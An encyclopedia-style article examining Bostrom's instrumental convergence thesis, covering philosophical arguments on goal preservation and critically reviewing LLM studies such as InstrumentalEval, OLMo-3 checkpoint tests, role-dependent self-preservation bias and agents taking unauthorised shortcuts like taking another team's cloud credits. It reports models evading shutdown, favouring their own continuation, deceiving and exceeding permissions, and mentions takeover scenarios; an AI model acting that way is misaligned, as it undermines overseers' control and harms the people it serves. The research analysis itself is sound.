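Southan and colleagues reject the claim that a rational agent "will tend to preserve its goals", which sounds like a prediction about behaviour. But in the discussion, Southan said the argument is not a prediction of what an agent will do. Southan also agreed that preserving a goal normally makes the agent more likely to achieve it, and is usually instrumentally rational. Southan claimed only that instrumental rationality doesn't *prohibit* abandoning a goal.

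This weaker claim is compatible with nearly everything Bostrom wrote. He said that an agent has "a present instrumental reason" to prevent changes to its final goals, and that many agents are likely to pursue the convergent values, but he did not say that rationality requires them to. Having a reason is also different from meeting a requirement of coherence. The encyclopedia's main entry, *Instrumental Rationality*, illustrates this with a woman who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes some other liquid for gin. On one theory, she has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, though her intentions would be coherent if she did. Similarly, Marian might become coherent by forgetting about the wall, and still have had a reason to press the button.

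The fact that rationality permits agents to drop their goals also doesn't show how often they will. No rule of rationality forbids a chess player to lose interest halfway through a game, but it's usually right to predict that most players will finish. So the timing problem doesn't defeat the prediction that agents will tend to keep their goals. It only partly undermines the claim that rationality requires them to. It shows that means-rationality alone doesn't oblige every conceivable agent to keep its goals, because some agents might simply drop them, but it doesn't show that an agent can rationally plan to lose a goal it still has.

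Even this limited success matters to anyone who wants to derive goal preservation from rationality alone. One of the LessWrong commenters fell back on arguing that developers will probably build machines that judge the future by their present values, because people are roughly like that, current systems seem to be a bit like that, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful machines that aren't. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that it assumes a superintelligence will resemble minds we know, whereas Bostrom meant his thesis to hold even for completely alien ones. Southan's objection is fair. The commenter's argument is better evidence about the machines people will build, but it no longer covers every intelligent agent.

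### Why random desires still favour keeping them

Gallow supports the prediction without saying that rationality requires anything. Sia, the imaginary superintelligence with random desires, can keep or replace her desires before choosing between two prizes, *a* and *b*. If she replaces them, the new ones will make her choose *a*.

Suppose first that she cares only about the prize. Then she never has a reason to change her desires. Half the time she prefers *a*, and changing makes no difference to her. The other half of the time she prefers *b*, and she wants to keep her desires so that she will choose *b*.

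Now suppose that she may also like or dislike the change itself. If she keeps her desires, she can choose either *a* or *b*. If she changes them, she can get only *a*. Gallow shows that she is more than 50% likely to keep her desires. If her liking for each of these three outcomes is an independent draw from the same distribution, each has a one-in-three chance of being her favourite, so she keeps her desires two-thirds of the time. With nine prizes instead of two, she would keep them 90% of the time.

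The result depends on several assumptions besides the random desires. Gallow has Sia compare the outcomes by her current desires, which takes for granted the standard that the timing problem calls into question. Sia also can't control what she will do once her desires have changed. Gallow mentions elsewhere that an agent might be able to bind its future self, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast. If Sia could commit herself to taking *b* whatever she came to want, changing her desires would also give her a choice of two outcomes. The four outcomes would then be equally likely to be her favourite, and the bias would disappear.

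Whether Sia keeps her desires also depends on the decision she faces. In another of Gallow's examples, she wants only to push the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pushing it makes her want only to push the right one, and pushing that one restores her original desire. She can keep her original desire by pushing neither button, but then she never pushes the left one. If she starts pushing, she will alternate between the buttons, and half of her pushes will be of the button she now wants to push.

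Gallow thinks the mechanism behind the bias is general enough to appear in many other decisions, and calls desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. But Gallow assigns no probabilities to the decisions a superintelligence might face, and so can't say how often the bias would determine the superintelligence's choice.

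## Tests of instrumental convergence on language models

Gallow called for empirical work on what machines will actually want. Such work had begun by 2022, when Ethan Perez and colleagues had language models write test questions for other language models. Some questions asked whether a model wanted to gain resources or keep its present goals. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, object to direct questions like these because a developer can train a model to deny that it wants to survive, yet leave its behavior unchanged.

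Newer tests describe a situation and record what the model proposes or does. Researchers often label a suspicious answer "instrumental convergence". Bostrom gave that name to a claim about many agents with a wide range of goals, so one model's answer can be evidence for the claim but not an instance of it.

### InstrumentalEval

In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues introduced the InstrumentalEval benchmark in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 tasks cover six behaviours: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-replicating, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deceiving people. Another language model judges whether each answer shows the behaviour being tested, and the "instrumental rate" is the share of answers that do.

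The six types only partly match Bostrom's five values. Evading shutdown and making copies are forms of self-preservation, but no type covers cognitive enhancement or technological perfection. The last three types are forms of concealment, which Bostrom discussed separately as part of the treacherous turn.

Some of the prompts also ask for the behaviour they test for. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) reprints one in which the model is helping to organise a climate conference that some influential sceptics plan to attend. The prompt asks for the model's plans, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice", so a model that lists such steps is answering the question. Yet Alparslan and colleagues told their judge to look for intermediate goals "that were not explicitly requested". A high score on tasks like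 this may show only that the model follows instructions.

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, found that adding a sentence or two to a prompt can greatly change the results. Hoscilowicz gave the tasks to six versions of Qwen3, a family of open models, and added one of two short endings to each prompt. One told the model to put its objective first and preserve its ability to act, and the other told it to be transparent and accept being overridden. For the larger model trained to follow instructions, the judge flagged 81.7% of answers with the first ending and 2.8% with the second. For the larger "base" model, which hadn't had that training, the figures were 60.0% and 25.4%.

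The models largely did what the ending told them to do, especially those trained to follow instructions. That looks more like taking aims from the prompt than having a settled goal. Hoscilowicz gives no rate for prompts with neither ending, so the results don't show how the models behave by default. Hoscilowicz also reports that the larger models had lower rates with the second ending, but for the instruction-following models, the percentages correspond to two flagged answers out of 71 for the larger model and three for the smaller.

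### One model at sixteen points in its training

It is hard to answer He and colleagues' question about reinforcement learning by comparing finished models, because they also differ in size, data and much else. Alparslan and colleagues instead followed a single model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers have published checkpoints, which are copies saved at many points during training. Alparslan's team gave 16 checkpoints the same 76 tasks, with the same system prompt and scoring, so differences in the results should come from the training in between.

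Once it has learned to predict text, OLMo-3 goes through three further stages:

1. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example answers.
2. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the better one.
3. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it attempts problems whose answers a program can check, for instance by running its code against a set of tests. Training then makes the kind of answer that passed more likely.

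Alparslan and colleagues regard reinforcement learning as the first of these stages to optimise behaviour directly against an objective. They reason that if the convergence thesis applies to language models, instrumental behaviour is likely to appear at this stage.

GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring 0.5 or more counted as instrumental. The table shows six of the 16 checkpoints.

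| Checkpoint | Answers flagged, out of 76 | Instrumental rate |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 19 | 25.0% |
| After DPO | 29 | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 200 (the highest) | 35 | 46.1% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| RLVR, step 1,375 | 13 | 17.1% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues report that this model's rate of instrumental behaviour rises early in RLVR and then falls below the rate measured after SFT. They conclude that RLVR doesn't steadily increase instrumental behaviour in the model.

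The fall is better supported than the rise. GPT-4o flagged 13 tasks after SFT but not at the end, and three at the end but not after SFT. If training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. Alparslan and colleagues' own tests, which use the scores themselves, also make chance an unlikely explanation. However, the paper gives a *p*-value of 0.015 in the abstract and 0.009 in the body for what appears to be the same test.

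Most of the rise happened during DPO, which left the rate at 38.2%. Over the first 450 steps of RLVR, the rate averaged 37.0% across the eight checkpoints other than step 200. Step 200 exceeded the DPO model by only six tasks, which could easily be chance, since it is the highest of 13 intermediate checkpoints. It seems more accurate to say that DPO raised the rate, and that RLVR left it about the same for 450 steps and then reduced it by more than two thirds. RLVR started from the DPO model, so its own effect was a fall of 20 tasks. That is twice the fall measured from SFT, and stronger evidence against the idea that this kind of training makes a model more power-seeking.

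In a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the rate also fell, from 35.5% after SFT to 22.4% at the end of training. Alparslan and colleagues tested only those two checkpoints of the larger model, so the results don't show whether its rate rose in between.

#### The second judge

All these figures depend on GPT-4o's judgement. As a check, Alparslan and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash score the same answers. The two judges agreed 68.75% of the time on average, from 55.3% at step 200 to 88.2% for the final model. Alparslan and colleagues call this moderate agreement and suggest that the final model's answers were easier to classify consistently.

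The agreement between GPT-4o and Gemini is much weaker than it sounds. GPT-4o flagged 31.7% of answers, so a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with it 68.3% of the time. After SFT and for the final model, the agreement is exactly what such a judge would produce (75.0% and 88.2%). The average gap between the two judges' scores at those checkpoints (0.303 and 0.224) also equals GPT-4o's average score, as it would if Gemini had given every answer a zero. Apparently, either Gemini found almost no instrumental behaviour at any stage or its scoring went wrong. In both cases, agreement was highest at the end because GPT-4o flagged the fewest answers there, and Gemini's scores provide no independent support for the decline.

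#### Other explanations for the decline

Every checkpoint got the same prompts, so their tone can't explain the decline by itself, but it could matter if training changed how the model reacts to a sinister tone. Alparslan and colleagues therefore labelled each prompt by whether it had a harmful tone, served a good cause or presented people as an obstacle. Together these labels accounted for about 15% of the variation in scores.

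They also removed from the scores any linear pattern that let a classifier tell harmful prompts from neutral ones. The average score at every checkpoint stayed the same to three decimal places. This oddly exact match would happen automatically if the procedure first centred each checkpoint's scores on their average, in which case the check couldn't have detected a problem.

Alparslan and colleagues limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 800 words, and OLMo-3-7B-Think reasons at length before answering. If later checkpoints reason for longer, some may have reached the limit before proposing anything a judge could flag.

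If the decline is real, one plausible reason is that programs for checking mathematics or code give a model little direct reward for gathering resources or staying switched on. Alparslan and colleagues also suggest that RLVR may make such answers less likely without removing whatever in the model produces them. A blogger's result from December 2026 on a related trait is consistent with this. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) used Olmo 3 to repeat an Apollo Research and OpenAI test of whether RLVR teaches a model to care about pleasing its grader, and did not find the effect.

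### Advice that depends on the model's role

InstrumentalEval records what a model writes about a hypothetical situation. Migliarini and colleagues also rely on text, but they look for inconsistency instead of suspicious content. They ask the model whether to replace an AI system with a candidate that does slightly better on benchmarks. The model answers each scenario twice, once as the existing system and once as the candidate, with identical figures. If it advises keeping the existing system in the first role and replacing it in the second, they count this as self-preservation bias.

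Across 1,000 scenarios, the rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and 13 of the 23 models exceeded 40%. The bias was greatest when the candidate was less than two percentage points better, which made the choice easiest to dispute. Models in the first role tended to bring up switching costs that the scenario hadn't mentioned, but dismissed the same costs in the second role.

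This is a real inconsistency, but it needn't come from any concern with survival. A model that simply argued for whichever system it had been told it was would score 100%. The effect of reasoning also favours this explanation, since Qwen3-8B's rate was 85.6% with reasoning switched off and 41.6% with it on. If the models had goals that surviving would help them achieve, better reasoning should have made them more likely to notice this, which is why Bostrom expected his thesis to hold best for the most intelligent agents.

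Presenting the successor as a continuation of the same model also reduced the bias. Bostrom would expect this from an agent that valued survival only as a means, because a successor with the same goals could carry on its work. But role-play would explain the result equally well, because this framing gives the model a reason to argue for both sides.

Migliarini and colleagues write that instrumental convergence "predicts that sufficiently advanced AI agents will resist shutdown", and call self-preservation a "necessary" subgoal. Both phrases are stronger than Bostrom's wording. A model with a rate of 3.5% does not count against the thesis as he worded it.

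### Conduct, with and without a reason

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models tools and seven tasks to complete in simulated computer systems with files, logs and written policies. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a cloud service is about to slow down because a team has overspent. The official procedure is to scale the service down and ask for a budget extension, and the shortcut is to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

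Every model did each task in eight versions, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Programs detected this from the final state of the system, so the result hardly depends on a judge's reading of the text, although the researchers added two cases by hand. The most informative versions are these, with 210 runs of each:

| Version | Shortcut allowed? | Does the shortcut help? | Runs with the shortcut |
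|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | Yes, but the official procedure also works | 4 |
| Success described as critical | No | Yes, but the official procedure also works | 4 |
| Official procedure blocked | No | Yes, and nothing else does | 37 |
| Permission given | Yes | Yes | 17 |
| Permission given, no benefit | Yes | No | 1 |

The last two rows are the best evidence in any of these studies that models do something *because* it is useful. The models had the same permission in both, but they took the shortcut 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't. The row for critical success is less informative than it looks, because a model that can succeed by the official procedure has little reason to break the rules, however much success matters.

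Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 of the cases. In most cases, the model had tried the official procedure first. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent long-term planning against users. They point out that some of the shortcuts aren't standard examples of instrumental convergence, although they use the label for all of them.

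Comparing versions of a task where an object is useful and where it is useless matters because a model can move toward the object even when it doesn't help. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language model finding its way through a grid. When a locked door blocked the route, the model always fetched the key, as a competent planner would. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the now useless key still influenced the model's path. Anyone who had seen only the version with the door would have attributed the model's movement toward the key entirely to planning.

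### Which of Bostrom's clauses a result can support

Tests of behaviour have little bearing on what Thorstad calls Goal Realization, the part of Bostrom's thesis about what would help agents. The designers of a test decide whether a shortcut would help, and the model's choice to take it or refuse it doesn't change that. A positive result can support Goal Pursuit, the part about what agents are likely to do, but only if the model acted as it did because of the benefit. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues have evidence that some models acted for this reason on some tasks. InstrumentalEval has no comparable control, so a flagged answer might come from instrumental reasoning, from the wording of the prompt, or from stories about rogue machines in the training data.

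No study here tests Bostrom's clause about a wide range of final goals. The 76 tasks of InstrumentalEval are instructions to an assistant, which may have the same final goal in every task, such as doing what the user asks, if it has one at all. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge that evidence of usefulness for a task doesn't by itself establish convergence across final goals. A closer test would keep the situation fixed and vary the goal. Researchers could train copies of one model to have quite different final goals, check that each copy pursued its goal in unfamiliar settings, and see whether they all gathered the same resources. They would also need a control version in which the resources were useless.

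Negative results are just as hard to interpret. GPT-5.5's negative result is evidence against the claim that every capable model will take whatever helps it. It is weaker evidence against a claim about "many" agents, and no evidence at all if GPT-5.5 has no lasting final goal, because the thesis would not apply to it. The same is true of the decline in OLMo-3, and Bostrom never claimed that training a model on mathematics would make it seek power.

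This leaves defenders of the thesis a lot of room. Arepo (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* that people have used the term too vaguely for it to have made meaningful predictions about the world. This criticism is fair for some recent usage. *The Veto Variable* (2026), for example, presents convergence as a "result" about sufficiently capable agents "whatever their terminal goal", then quotes Bostrom's more cautious sentence as the precise statement. But a version of the thesis about a particular kind of system can be tested. How often models took the permitted shortcut depended on whether it helped, and equal rates would have counted against the thesis.

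Taking another team's cloud credits is also very far from disempowering humanity, so these results provide almost no evidence about the stronger claim that Thorstad thinks the argument for catastrophe needs. A model whose behaviour doesn't support Bostrom's thesis could still be dangerous. Brad Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that reinforcement learning and the personas that models adopt could give them a tendency to seek power that serves no further goal. Such a model might be good at hacking but bad at judging whether a plan could work, so it might carry out dangerous steps of a takeover that had no chance of succeeding.
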